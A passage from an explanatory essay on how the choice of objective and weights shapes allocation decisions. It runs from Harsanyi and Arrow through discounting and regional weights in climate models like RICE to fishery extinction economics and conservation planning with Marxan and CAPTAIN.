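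The main dispute over the theorem is about what these utilities measure. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that Harsanyi had not shown that they are connected to well-being. A cautious person may turn down a gamble that a bold person would take, yet benefit at least as much from a large harvest. If so, the sum of people's utilities need not be the sum of their well-being, and the theorem doesn't support utilitarianism as people usually understand it.

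In *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, Greaves (2016) defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" has no precise quantitative meaning of its own that anyone could check these utilities against. Her argument is persuasive to the extent that nobody has another way to say that one improvement in a life is exactly twice as large as another. But people make rough comparisons of that sort without thinking about gambles, and a measure based on risk could conflict with those comparisons.

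*The utilitarian relevance of the aggregation theorem* answers Sen in another way. It starts with a utilitarian ranking of risk-free options, based on the sum of people's utilities, and proves that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of that sum. This ties the theorem more closely to utilitarianism, but the weights still matter, because a weight of 4 on B would reverse the allocation.

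In Harsanyi's second argument, an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone. If the two districts have equal populations and everyone in a district fares alike, the largest total gives the observer an even chance of 300 or 0. The product gives an even chance of 150 or 50, and maximin gives a certain 75. An observer who looks only at the average will choose the largest total, and a more cautious one may choose either of the others. This uncertainty makes the choice impartial, but the choice now depends on the observer's attitude to risk, as it depended on α before.

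### What Arrow proved

People often cite a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 as proof that no satisfactory way of combining preferences exists. Arrow proved something narrower. He asked how to turn people's rankings of some options into a single social ranking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions he imposed:

1. The procedure works whatever rankings people happen to have.
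2. It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
4. Nobody is a dictator, someone whose strict preferences society always shares.
5. Society's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With more than two options, no procedure meets all five.

Majority voting can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three councillors vote on the reservoir plans, called Total, Product and Maximin. The first councillor ranks them in that order. The second prefers Product, then Maximin, then Total, and the third prefers Maximin, then Total, then Product. Total beats Product, Product beats Maximin, and Maximin beats Total, each by two votes to one, so no plan beats both of the others.

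The third councillor's ranking is a little odd, since she prefers both extremes to the plan between them. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting works when the options lie along a line and each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. With an odd number of voters, the favourite of the voter in the middle wins. Values of α lie along a line, so a council whose members ranked them this way could vote on α. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule that out, because it concerns procedures that must handle every possible set of rankings.

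A welfare function avoids Arrow's theorem differently, by using more information. Arrow, who called his conditions "value judgments", allowed only rankings because he thought, as Robbins had, that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Sen later showed that knowing how strong each person's preferences are isn't enough to avoid the theorem unless they can also be compared between people. With such comparisons, both the utilitarian sum and maximin are available. The theorem therefore neither rules out these objectives nor helps anyone choose between them.

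### The price of fairness

Another approach is to measure how much total benefit a fair allocation gives up. In 2011 the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis defined the price of fairness as the share of the largest possible total that is lost by choosing a fair solution instead. They proved that, for n parties, it is at most

> 1 − (2√n − 1) / n for the largest product
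>
> 1 − 4n / (n + 1)² for maximin

These bounds require that every party has the same maximum attainable benefit and that any mixture of two attainable outcomes is also attainable. The clinic's three sites would fail the second condition. With two parties, the bounds are about 9 per cent for the product and 11 per cent for maximin. With a hundred, they are 81 and 96 per cent. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) reviews when losses can reach these limits. For maximin they can with any number of parties, and for the product they can when the number of parties is a square number, such as 4 or 9. With two parties, the loss under the product is never more than about 7 per cent.

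The loss in total benefit under maximin reaches its limit with a different pair of districts. District A yields 2 units of benefit per unit of water but has fields for only 50 units of water, while district B yields 1 per unit and has room for all 100. Each district can get at most 100 units of benefit. The largest possible total is 150, with 100 units of benefit in A and 50 in B. Maximin gives each district about 66.7, for a total of 133.3, which is one ninth, or 11 per cent, less.

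The original reservoir does not meet the condition, since A could get up to 300 and B only 100. Maximising the product reduces the total by a third and maximin reduces it by half, far more than the bounds of 9 and 11 per cent. Quoting those bounds to reassure A's farmers would therefore mislead them. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) gives limits for cases like this, where the maximum benefits differ.

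The agency could make the condition hold by measuring each district's benefit as a share of its own maximum. A unit of water would then add one percentage point in either district, so every full split would have the same total, and the agency could choose a fair one without lowering it. But this change of units is a value judgement, because it treats 3 units of benefit in A as mattering no more than 1 in B.

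The word "price" also makes the largest total the standard, so any other allocation counts as a loss. But when the allocation changes from maximin to the largest total, the worse-off district loses all 75 units of its benefit. In *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) examine how to design the "right" objective for an allocation problem, and concede that what counts as right "can be fairly nebulous".

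### Reading weights off past decisions

Mathematics leaves the weights open, and an agency may not be able to find them in its past decisions either. Suppose that for thirty years it gave A 75 units and B 25. According to the table, an agency with α = 0.5 would do this. So would an agency that wanted the largest total but believed that B had a right to 25 units. The record would also be the same if officials had chosen the split once and never looked at it again.

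People can infer more when there are many recipients and good evidence of how much each would gain. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) developed a method for this and tried it on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about 20 US dollars. The programme ranked households within poor villages by a poverty score. A high rank could mean that the programme favoured a kind of household or that such households gained more from the money, and the ranking alone cannot distinguish the two.

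Fortunately, the programme had started as an experiment. Out of 506 villages, 320 chosen at random joined in 1998, and the other 186 had to wait until 2000. Comparing them allowed Björkegren and colleagues to estimate how much different kinds of household gained in consumption, young children's health and school attendance. They then looked for the weights that would best explain the ranking of 7,767 households, using a model in which the value of enrolling a household is

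> w × (1 + β₁ × gain in consumption + β₂ × change in sick days + β₃ × change in missed school days)

Here w is the weight on the household, which can vary with its income, its size, whether it is indigenous, and the age and education of its head. The three βs measure how much each result counts, and the 1 is the value of enrolling a household regardless of the results.

To separate the weights from the gains, the method needs characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not how much the policy favours it. Björkegren and colleagues used details of household make-up, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, assuming that the policy did not value a household more or less because of them. Comparing households with the same weight but different gains then shows how much gains affect the ranking, while comparing households with similar gains but different ranks shows whom the ranking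 favours.

The score ranked indigenous households well above otherwise similar ones. But these households also gained more from the money, and after adjustment for this, their implied weight was about a sixth lower than that of other households. The ranking was consistent with extra weight on poorer, larger and less educated households. About 55 per cent of the programme's implied value came from enrolment itself and about 45 per cent from higher consumption. Health and schooling together accounted for less than 1 per cent, although policy documents had named both as goals.

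Other values would have produced different rankings from the same data. A programme designed only to improve schooling would have put households with higher incomes first, and one designed only to raise consumption would have given indigenous households even more priority. When Mexico revised the score in 2003, the implied weight on indigenous households became slightly positive and the extra weight on poorer households shrank. In 2023 Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 429 Mexican residents, who also gave indigenous households a slightly positive weight and valued children's health more than the original ranking implied.

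The finding about indigenous households depends on how the model measures consumption. The main version uses the logarithm of consumption, so a 10 per cent rise counts the same for a poor household as for a richer one. This already favours poor households, because a given number of pesos is a larger percentage of their spending. When Björkegren and colleagues counted pesos directly, the implied weight on indigenous households turned positive, though it was still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest. It is therefore safer to conclude that larger gains explain much of these households' high rank than to conclude that the programme valued them less.

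An implied weight also doesn't show what anybody intended. The programme's administrators first classified households as poor or not by income per head, then built a score from household characteristics to match that classification as closely as possible. They may never have considered what weight to give an indigenous family. Policymakers may also have misjudged who would gain, or responded to signs of need that aren't in the data. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities, and suggest comparing the implied weights with the values that policymakers and citizens say they hold, so that a government can change the policy where the two differ.

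That is a better use for such weights than copying them into the next program. A past allocation can reflect prejudice, lobbying or a simple mistake, and the method will find weights that fit it just as it would for a fair one. The same caution applies to climate models when modellers derive the weights across countries from the existing distribution of income. If the water agency derived α = 0.5 from its thirty years of records and used it in the reservoir program, B would keep getting 25 units, even if the only reason for that figure was that nobody from B had taken part in the earlier decisions.

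## Climate models: changing only the objective

As with the reservoir, economists can test how a change of objective affects the output of cost-benefit climate models, which cover the world economy over several centuries. These models calculate how fast to cut carbon dioxide emissions, and governments have used their results.

The best known are DICE, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus developed, and RICE, its regional version, which divides the world into 12 regions. RICE works roughly like this:

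1. Each region produces goods, and producing them emits carbon dioxide.
2. The carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere and warms the planet over decades.
3. Warming destroys part of each region's output.
4. A region can cut its emissions, but each further cut costs more than the last.
5. People consume whatever is left after damage, cuts and saving.

The options are schedules of cuts. In the 2010 version of RICE a schedule has one number for each region in each decade from 2005 to 2595, or 720 numbers. Deeper cuts now leave people with less to consume in the near future and more later on. The objective gives each schedule a score:

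> sum over all regions and periods of: population × weight × u(c) / (1 + δ)ᵗ

Here c is consumption per person and u(c) is the utility a person gets from it. The usual formula for u is the alpha-fairness formula used for the reservoir, with η (eta) in place of α. Multiplying by population is also a choice, because it makes the objective depend on the number of people.

Under the best schedule of emissions cuts with a single worldwide carbon price, avoiding the last ton costs as much as the damage it would have done, measured in today's money. The damage from one extra ton is called the social cost of carbon. If it is $50, it is worth avoiding a ton for $40 but not for $60. A carbon tax of $50 would lead companies to make the same cuts, so modellers often report their result as an "optimal carbon price".

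### The weight on time

Carbon dioxide emitted today will warm the planet for centuries, so the discount rate matters a great deal. Damage of $100 a century from now counts as about $22.60 today at a rate of 1.5 per cent, and as about $5.20 at 3 per cent. A project that prevents this damage for $10 is therefore worth doing at 1.5 per cent but not at 3 per cent, although the climate, the damage and the cost are the same.

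Many economists build the rate from a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928:

> r = δ + η × g

The discount rate r applies to money. Pure time preference, δ (delta), is the rate at which the objective discounts people's utility just because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g. Aversion to inequality, η (eta), measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income.

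The formula combines a forecast with value judgements. Economists can be right or wrong about g, but no measurement will show what δ ought to be. If future people are poorer than we are, g is negative, and damage to them could count for more than the same damage today.

RICE sets η at 1.5, so if consumption per person grows by 2 per cent a year, the growth term is 3 per cent. With a δ of 1.5 per cent, the total rate is 4.5 per cent, and $100 of damage a century from now counts as $1.23 today. With a δ of 0.1 per cent, the total rate is 3.1 per cent and the same damage counts as $4.72, nearly four times as much.

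Those two values of δ come from the best-known dispute in climate economics. In 2006 a review led by the British economist Nicholas Stern recommended fast, deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus favoured a slower start. Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, attribute most of the difference between Stern's and Nordhaus's estimates to the discount rate.

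Nordhaus took his rate from market returns. If investments earn 3 per cent, $5.20 invested today grows to $100 in a century. Anyone who spends $10 to prevent $100 of damage could therefore have done better by investing the $10 and leaving the proceeds to the people harmed. This argument is strong if somebody actually invests the money and passes it on, but otherwise the people harmed get neither the protection nor the compensation. Market rates also change for reasons that have little to do with what we owe to later generations. Guerriero and colleagues note that estimates of the social cost of carbon rose when interest rates fell.

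Stern chose δ on ethical grounds because, like Ramsey, he saw no reason to care less about people who are born later. His δ of 0.1 per cent allows only for the chance that humanity dies out from a cause other than climate change, leaving nobody for climate change to harm. That rate corresponds to a 9.5 per cent risk of extinction within a century.

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that a δ of zero would place too great a burden on people alive now, because a tiny benefit to each of endlessly many future generations could justify enormous sacrifices today. Even with a δ of zero, the growth term discounts benefits to people who will be richer. This weakens Arrow's objection but doesn't remove it, because growth may be slow. The philosopher John Broome has raised the practical worry that a low rate might be ethically right but still do harm if it requires greater sacrifices than today's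 voters will accept.

Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO₂*, estimated the cost at $185 a ton, when the US government's figure was $51. Rennert told China Dialogue that they had updated every part of the calculation and combined the parts in a new open-source model. According to Guerriero and colleagues, halving the discount rate from 3 per cent to 1.5 per cent nearly quadrupled the mean estimate, from $80 to $308.

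Lang (2026), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, ran RICE with Nordhaus's and Stern's values of δ, which climate scientists cannot measure, and changed nothing else in the model. With Nordhaus's 1.5 per cent, the best carbon price for 2025 was $25 a ton and warming peaked at 3.00°C. With Stern's 0.1 per cent, the price was $100 and the peak was 1.84°C. (Nordhaus's 1.5 per cent is δ only, whereas the 1.5 per cent in the estimates by Rennert and colleagues is the whole discount rate.)

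Guerriero and colleagues cite a finding that differences in the discount rate account for only about a quarter of the variation among published estimates of the social cost of carbon. Much of the rest comes from other choices and from uncertainty about the climate and the economy.

Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, points out that researchers choose the rate themselves. Economists cannot ask people who are not yet born how much weight future generations should get. They could survey people alive today, but they do not usually base the rate on such surveys.

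### The weight on place

The objective also has a weight for each region. Several leading models, including RICE, give richer regions higher weights instead of weighting all regions equally. These are called Negishi weights, after the economist Takashi Negishi, who proved in 1960 that maximising a suitably weighted sum of people's utilities can reproduce the outcome of a competitive market.

If two people have incomes of $40,000 and $2,000, and utility is the logarithm of income, an extra dollar adds 1/40,000 to the first person's utility and 1/2,000 to the second's, which is 20 times as much. A Negishi weight is proportional to one divided by the utility of an extra dollar, so the richer person's welfare gets 20 times the weight of the poorer person's. This cancels the difference in utility, so an extra dollar counts the same whoever has it. The gap in weights is larger in RICE, where η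 is 1.5. Lang calculates that the weight on the United States in 2025 is roughly 70 times the weight on Africa.

Critics find it outrageous to value the welfare of the rich more highly. They also consider the models inconsistent for discounting damage to future people because they will be richer and so will miss the money less, while ignoring this reasoning when the richer people live in another country today.

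One defence is that the weights describe markets and are not ethical recommendations. Nordhaus wrote that if the existing distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties" (quoted by Lang). A forecast of this kind can be useful, but it can't by itself show that governments should adopt the resulting carbon price. It may also describe markets inaccurately. RICE adjusts its weights in every period, and other economists have shown that this distorts how regions trade off the present against the future, so the result need not be the efficient market outcome.

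Another defence of Negishi weights is political. With equal weights and no further limits, the program would transfer money from rich regions to poor ones until everybody consumed the same amount, which rich countries would never agree to. Negishi weights prevent this because moving a dollar between regions no longer raises the score. But a modeller can keep the weights equal and forbid transfers with a constraint. The constraint rules out only what seems unrealistic, whereas Negishi weights also make a flood or a failed harvest in a poor country count for less.

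Economists who want to keep efficiency and fairness separate argue, third, that a uniform carbon price achieves a given cut in emissions at the lowest monetary cost, and that governments can deal with poverty in other ways. This argument relies on the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, under which a policy is efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. Guerriero and colleagues report Amartya Sen's reply that the criterion is unnecessary if the winners do compensate the losers, since everyone then gains, and that the mere possibility of compensation doesn't help losers who never receive it.

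Lang tested what difference the weights make. He ran RICE with Negishi weights, with equal weights and one worldwide carbon price, and with equal weights and a separate price for each region. No run allowed transfers between regions. The results, in 2022 dollars per ton, were:

| Objective and prices | Price in 2025 (δ = 1.5%) | Peak warming | Price in 2025 (δ = 0.1%) | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
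| Negishi weights | $25 | 3.00°C | $100 | 1.84°C |
| Equal weights, one price | $29 | 2.93°C | $121 | 1.73°C |
| Equal weights, regional prices | $5 to $338 | 2.60°C | $23 to over $638 | 1.59°C |

With Nordhaus's δ, equal weights raise the uniform price by about 15 per cent and lower total industrial emissions by about 5 per cent. Letting prices differ between regions lowers emissions by 21 per cent. Because RICE-2010 is an old model, the differences between the runs are more informative than the dollar amounts. They suggest that the level of a uniform price depends much more on the weight on time than on the weight on place.

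With regional pricing, the 2025 carbon price is $338 in the United States, $199 in the European Union, $32 in China and $5 in Africa. The program equalises the welfare each region gives up to avoid its last ton of emissions, and $338 means about as much to an average American in the model as $5 does to an average African. Emissions rise in the three poorest regions, but the extra cuts elsewhere are larger. Over the whole period, rich regions lose and poor regions gain, although after 2150 every region consumes more than it would under Negishi weights.

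The world could avoid the same number of tons for less money than under this plan by cutting less in America and more in Africa. Factories might also move to where carbon prices are lower. Lang suggests that charges on imports or binding limits on emissions could prevent that.

Equal weights do not always lead to stricter policy. Lang's simplified example has a rich and a poor region. If warming does half as much damage in the poor region as in the rich one, relative to the size of each economy, equal weights lower the uniform price by 17 per cent. If it does twice as much, they raise the price by 16 per cent. In RICE the price rises mainly because of Africa, which suffers the most damage for its size and has the fastest-growing population. When Lang gave Africa the same sensitivity to temperature as the United States, the equal-weight run with one price peaked at 3.00°C, as the Negishi run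 had. Weighting everybody equally therefore raises the price only in combination with a factual estimate of how badly warming will hurt Africa, and that estimate could be wrong.

Lang also calculated the worldwide price that would be best for each region: $64 a ton for Africa, $30 for the United States and $7 for Russia. Under some simplifying assumptions, the Negishi price is the average of these regional prices weighted by the size of each economy, and the equal-weight price is roughly their average weighted by population. Lang compares the first to "one dollar, one vote" and the second to "one person, one vote", which makes the choice easier to explain without marginal utility. A country with many people and little money has more weight in the second average than in the first.

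All these runs assume that everyone in a region has the same income, so a poor farmer in the United States counts as an average American and a billionaire in Africa counts as an average African.

### What researchers usually do

Economists can make a similar correction to the social cost of carbon by applying equity weights, which count a dollar of damage for more when it falls on a poorer person. Guerriero and colleagues cite an estimate that these weights can raise the social cost of carbon eightfold. This is much more than Lang's 15 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. The eightfold rise is in the value of the damage from one more ton, expressed in the money of a comparatively rich person, while Lang's price also includes what the cuts would cost poor regions.

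Guerriero and colleagues examined a database of 515 studies with original estimates of the social cost of carbon. The share using equity weights fell from almost 40 per cent of studies published between 2000 and 2005 to fewer than 5 per cent of those published between 2020 and 2025. Many studies use average world consumption, which does not distinguish rich people from poor people. Using this average has the same effect as deciding that a dollar lost in Niger matters no more than a dollar lost in Norway.

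Testing more than one discount rate has also become less common. Around 60 per cent of studies in the 2000s did so, compared with fewer than half of those published between 2015 and 2025. A study that reports one estimate at one rate may be sound, but its readers can't see how much the estimate depends on the rate.

Valuing deaths requires another judgement. Many estimates value a life by how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying, and richer people can pay more. In one calculation that Guerriero and colleagues report, one death in Ireland counts as much as 76 in Niger. Valuing every life at the world average raises the social cost of carbon in that calculation from $237 to $380 a ton. The usual defence of unequal values is again the Kaldor–Hicks argument that money could in principle compensate people for a higher risk at the price they themselves put on it. But a family in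 Niger may accept a low price because it is poor, and it is hard to see why that should make its members' deaths matter less.

The number η also affects how a model treats risk. If an extra dollar matters more to people when they are poor, a disaster that makes them poor should count for more than its average cost. Yet many studies average the damage over all scenarios before applying η, so a 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000 counts the same as losing $100 for certain. The same number is thus used to compare rich and poor countries, present and future people, and good and bad luck. A researcher who raises η to help today's poor countries also raises the discount rate, which lowers the value of protecting a richer future. Some economists therefore use a separate number for each comparison, though they then need a reason to treat inequality between countries differently from inequality between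 generations.

### Several objectives at once

Some disputes about climate policy concern the goal more than the weights. Kaufman (2026) argues in *What economists just don't get about climate change* that economists tend to ask which policy cuts the next ton of emissions most cheaply, while campaigners want changes to the whole system that will bring net emissions towards zero over several decades. A costly programme to build a new kind of power grid may look essential to the campaigners' goal even if it looks like a poor way to cut the next ton.

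A model can keep such goals separate and show the trade-offs between them. Researchers at Delft University of Technology built one called JUSTICE. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which 12 learned policies each set one region's emission cuts and savings for every year from 2015 to 2300. All 12 share two goals, low warming and high world output. Biswas and colleagues trained them with 100 different weightings of the goals and kept the 22 results that no other result beat on both. Negotiators could choose among these.

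RICE50+, a newer relative of RICE with 57 regions, gives a single best solution. That solution is near the middle of the 22 JUSTICE policies, one of which did slightly better on both goals. The two models differ in climate model and search method as well as objective, so this comparison is weaker evidence about objectives than Lang's runs, which all used the same model.

The two goals in JUSTICE still encode value judgements. It measures the economy by adding up output across the world, so a dollar counts the same in every region, as it does with Negishi weights. Its climate score is one divided by the warming in degrees. Going from 1 to 1.5 degrees lowers that score by 0.33, while going from 3 to 3.5 degrees lowers it by only 0.05, although most economists expect each further degree to do more damage than the last. The output goal accounts for some of that damage, but a different temperature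 score could well have produced a different set of 22. The training also used weighted sums of the two goals, which could have missed some compromises, as they missed the clinic halfway between two towns.

Biswas and colleagues also measured how unequally the regions emitted. Of the three policies they examined closely, the compromise had lower average inequality than either the one that favoured the climate or the one that favoured the economy. This was a by-product, since equal emissions were not one of the objectives set for JUSTICE. Under RICE50+, inequality rose sharply by 2100. Equal emissions are not the same as a fair sharing of the burden, because some regions can cut emissions much more cheaply than others and some have already grown rich on fossil fuels.

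A later version includes theories of justice explicitly. In *Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models*, Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2026) compared a utilitarian objective with a prioritarian one, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. The prioritarian objective led to deeper emissions cuts, with developed regions making a larger share of them. Differences in values explained over 50 per cent of the variation in the model's emissions cuts by 2050. Uncertainty about population and economic growth explained less, and uncertainty about how the climate responds explained the least. The social and economic uncertainties became more important towards the end of the century.

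The 50 per cent figure depends on which values and futures the researchers included. It would have been smaller if they had tried only similar ethical views. Even so, better climate science alone would not have settled the model's recommendation for 2050. A companion abstract by Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel (2026), in *Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty*, applies this to deadlocked negotiations. It helps to know whether the two sides disagree about the facts or about what matters, because more research may help with the first kind of disagreement but probably won't help with the second.

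### Choosing without an agreed rate

Optimising requires a planner who knows how the climate and the economy work and which discount rate to use. Manski (2026) argues in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* that nobody knows this much, and that researchers often hide the problem by making firm predictions from assumptions they can't support. He objects, for instance, to averaging the forecasts of different climate models as though each deserved equal weight.

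He still prefers models to arguments that count only one side, because a model with a stated objective at least has to include both the damage from warming and the cost of preventing it. In his view, mainstream reports tend to stress the damage and pass over the cost, while sceptical reports do the reverse.

Manski and his co-authors recommend a rule called minimax regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been, and under the rule we choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the right discount rate for the earlier project, which costs $10 and prevents $100 of damage in a century, could be either 1.5 or 3 per cent. If we build it and 3 per cent is right, we have wasted $4.80. If we don't build it and 1.5 per cent is right, we have missed a gain of $12.60. Under minimax regret we would therefore build, because $4.80 is the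 smaller regret.

The minimax-regret rule would favour building until the cost reached about $13.90. A planner with a single discount rate of 2 per cent would stop at nearly the same point. That rate is below 2.25 per cent, the midpoint of the two rates, because more money is at stake when the low rate is right. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied the rule to a range of discount rates and several climate models, and their results also supported a rate of 2 per cent. The exact match with this small example is a coincidence, but the rule does tend to favour low rates.

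The rule can be applied without saying how likely each rate is to be right, but somebody still has to choose the range of rates. If the range also included 0.5 per cent, the project would be worth building at any cost up to about $33. The rule also treats a disagreement about values as if it were uncertainty about a fact. A philosopher who thinks it unjust to discount people for being born later thinks the higher rate is wrong, rather than a possibility to insure against, and may see no reason to compromise with it. Manski acknowledges a further limit of the 2022 model, which measures welfare by discounted world output and so takes no account of who gets that output.

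### What the United States government does

The journalist Lisa Friedman reports that the US government's figure for the social cost of carbon was $42 a ton under Barack Obama, less than $5 in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden.

Changes in the science explain only part of this. According to the news site Quartz, the figure from Trump's first term included only damage inside the United States, while Biden's included damage everywhere. Under 2003 guidance described by the National Law Review, agencies are supposed to consider domestic effects and use discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about 12 cents today.

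Counting only domestic damage gives foreigners a weight of zero. A government can argue that it answers to its own citizens, who pay for emissions cuts. But most of the damage from any one country's emissions happens elsewhere, so if every country ignored that damage, all could end up worse off than if they had all counted it.

In his second term, Trump ended the practice of keeping an official figure. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, a White House memorandum of 5 May 2025, Clark (2025) tells agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly requires. He expects the cases in which they must put a money value on emissions to be "few to none", and says any unavoidable analysis should normally cover only domestic effects. His main reason is that the estimates are too uncertain and would mislead the public. The uncertainties he lists include future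 economic growth, the link between warming and economic harm, and the choice of discount rate.

The Environmental Protection Agency followed this approach a month later, when it proposed to repeal limits on carbon pollution from power plants. Its analysis put no money value on the climate damage, as Chemnick (2025) reports in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. In February 2026 the administration also revoked the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, which had created the legal duty to regulate them. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*, expected several court challenges to the repeal of the finding.

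Clark is right that the estimates are very uncertain, and the gap between $80 and $308 shows that part of the uncertainty is about values. But leaving the damage out of a sum of costs and benefits has the same effect on the total as entering zero, just as leaving the river out of 3a + b gave it no water. Suppose a rule for power plants costs $60 per ton of carbon dioxide it prevents and has no other benefits. It passes with Biden's figure of $190 and fails with Obama's $42. With no figure, it would fail even if it cost only $1 a ton.

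## Fisheries, rivers and protected areas: what counts as the best use of nature

The discount rate that makes distant climate damage look small can also make it profitable to wipe out a species. The mathematician Colin Clark (1973) showed in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* that even a single owner with complete control of a population may make the most money by killing every animal. Overfishing is often explained by the fact that nobody owns the sea, so any fish one boat leaves behind will go to another, but Clark's result means that ownership alone may not prevent it.

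In the simplest version, a population of x animals grows each year by

> r × x × (1 − x / K)

Here K is the largest population that the habitat can support, and r is the growth rate when animals are few and have plenty of room. Every animal sells for the same price and costs nothing to catch. The owner maximises the value of all future catches, discounted at a yearly rate d. The best population to keep is then

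> (K / 2) × (1 − d / r), or zero if d is at least as large as r

The owner is comparing two investments. One more animal left alive adds r × (1 − 2x / K) animals a year, and the money from selling it would earn d. The best population is the one at which the two returns are equal. If K is 1,000 and r is 0.5, the results are:

| Discount rate | Population kept | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 125 |
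| 5% | 450 | about 124 |
| 25% | 250 | about 94 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, reducing the population from 500 to 450 gives the owner 50 extra fish now but reduces the catch by 1.25 fish every year after that. Those lost fish are worth 25 fish today, so the owner gains.

A discount rate of 50 per cent is extreme, but much lower rates can have the same effect on animals that breed slowly. Clark's best-known example is the blue whale. For a species with an r of 0.05, a rate of 5 per cent is enough to make extinction the optimal policy. An owner with 1,000 such whales could sell 500 now and catch 12.5 a year for ever, which together would be worth 750 whales today. Selling all of them at once would be worth 1,000. An American agency that applied the official rates of 3 and 7 per cent to this species would keep 200 whales at 3 per cent and none at 7 per cent.

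### What the extinction result depends on

The assumption that catching is free matters a lot, because the last few animals are usually hard to find. Suppose that catching a whale costs 100/x of its price when x whales are left, so the cost is half the price at 200 whales and the full price at 100. The owner will then never reduce the population below 100, whatever the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the best population of the slow-breeding species rises from 0 to 250, because reducing the population also makes every later catch more expensive.

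Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, makes a similar objection to Smith's extinction result. He shows that it depends on special assumptions about harvesting technology, and that under a more standard assumption even a very slow-growing species should survive. Sinn also notes that Clark, in work with Gordon Munro, had stressed that extinction is optimal only if several further conditions hold.

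Costs don't reliably protect the animals, though. Better sonar lowers them, and animals that gather in large groups may stay easy to catch even when few are left. Buyers may also pay more for a rare animal. If the price of a whale doubled, the owner in the example could profitably hunt until 50 were left instead of 100.

Whether extinction is optimal can also depend on the starting population. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, drop the assumption that each extra animal caught is worth as much as the last. This is realistic if a huge catch would flood the market. They find that when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is optimal only if the starting population is small. But Cropper, in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, shows that if a species needs some minimum number to survive,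 extinction is optimal at any discount rate when the starting population is small enough, partly because a population below the minimum will die out whatever the owner does.

An owner who counts only sales has no reason to keep a species that grows more slowly than invested money, unless costs or prices provide one. The mathematics therefore does not show that profit always leads to extinction.

### Choosing land to protect

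Conservation planners can treat the survival of species as a constraint or as an objective. Marxan, the most widely used planning program, normally treats it as a constraint, minimising the cost of meeting a set of targets, such as protecting a tenth of every species' range. A planner can instead make it the objective by fixing the budget and minimising the number of species lost.

Suppose ten species live on three sites. The first site has six of them and costs 2 million, the second has three others and costs 2 million, and the third has one rare frog and costs 6 million. A program that must protect every species selects all three sites, for 10 million. A program that protects as many species as possible for 4 million selects the first two and leaves the frog unprotected. If the planner requires both full protection and a budget of 4 million, no plan meets both requirements. The first approach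 shows a government what it would cost to keep every species, but if the budget is smaller than that, someone has to decide which species to lose.

What the planner maximises within the budget also matters. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, built a program called CAPTAIN that learns by trial and error which places to protect as people and a changing climate put pressure on wildlife. They trained it with different rewards, tested each version on 250 simulated landscapes, and compared the results with protecting places at random:

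- With a reward for preventing extinctions, it did 26 per cent better than random choice at saving species.
- With a reward for saving commercially valuable species, such as timber trees, it did only 10.9 per cent better.
- With a reward for the amount of land protected, it protected 27.6 per cent more land by buying the cheapest places, and lost 13.6 per cent more species than random choice did.

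Species losses under the commercial and land-area rewards varied so much between landscapes that they did not differ significantly from losses under random choice, which is a poor result for a conservation plan. Nearly 200 countries have committed to protecting 30 per cent of land and sea by 2030, and a government could reach that figure with land that nobody wanted to farm or mine. Under the agreement, protected areas should also represent different ecosystems, but this is harder to measure than area.

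Silvestro and colleagues also compared CAPTAIN with Marxan on data for 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar. The budget allowed protection of at most a tenth of the mapped area, and the target was to protect a tenth of every species' range. CAPTAIN met the target for all species in 68 per cent of runs, and Marxan did so in no more than 2 per cent. CAPTAIN's developers ran this test, and they gave Marxan a budget limit it does not normally have. The result is evidence of how well the two programs search, but it has little bearing on which objective a planner should adopt.

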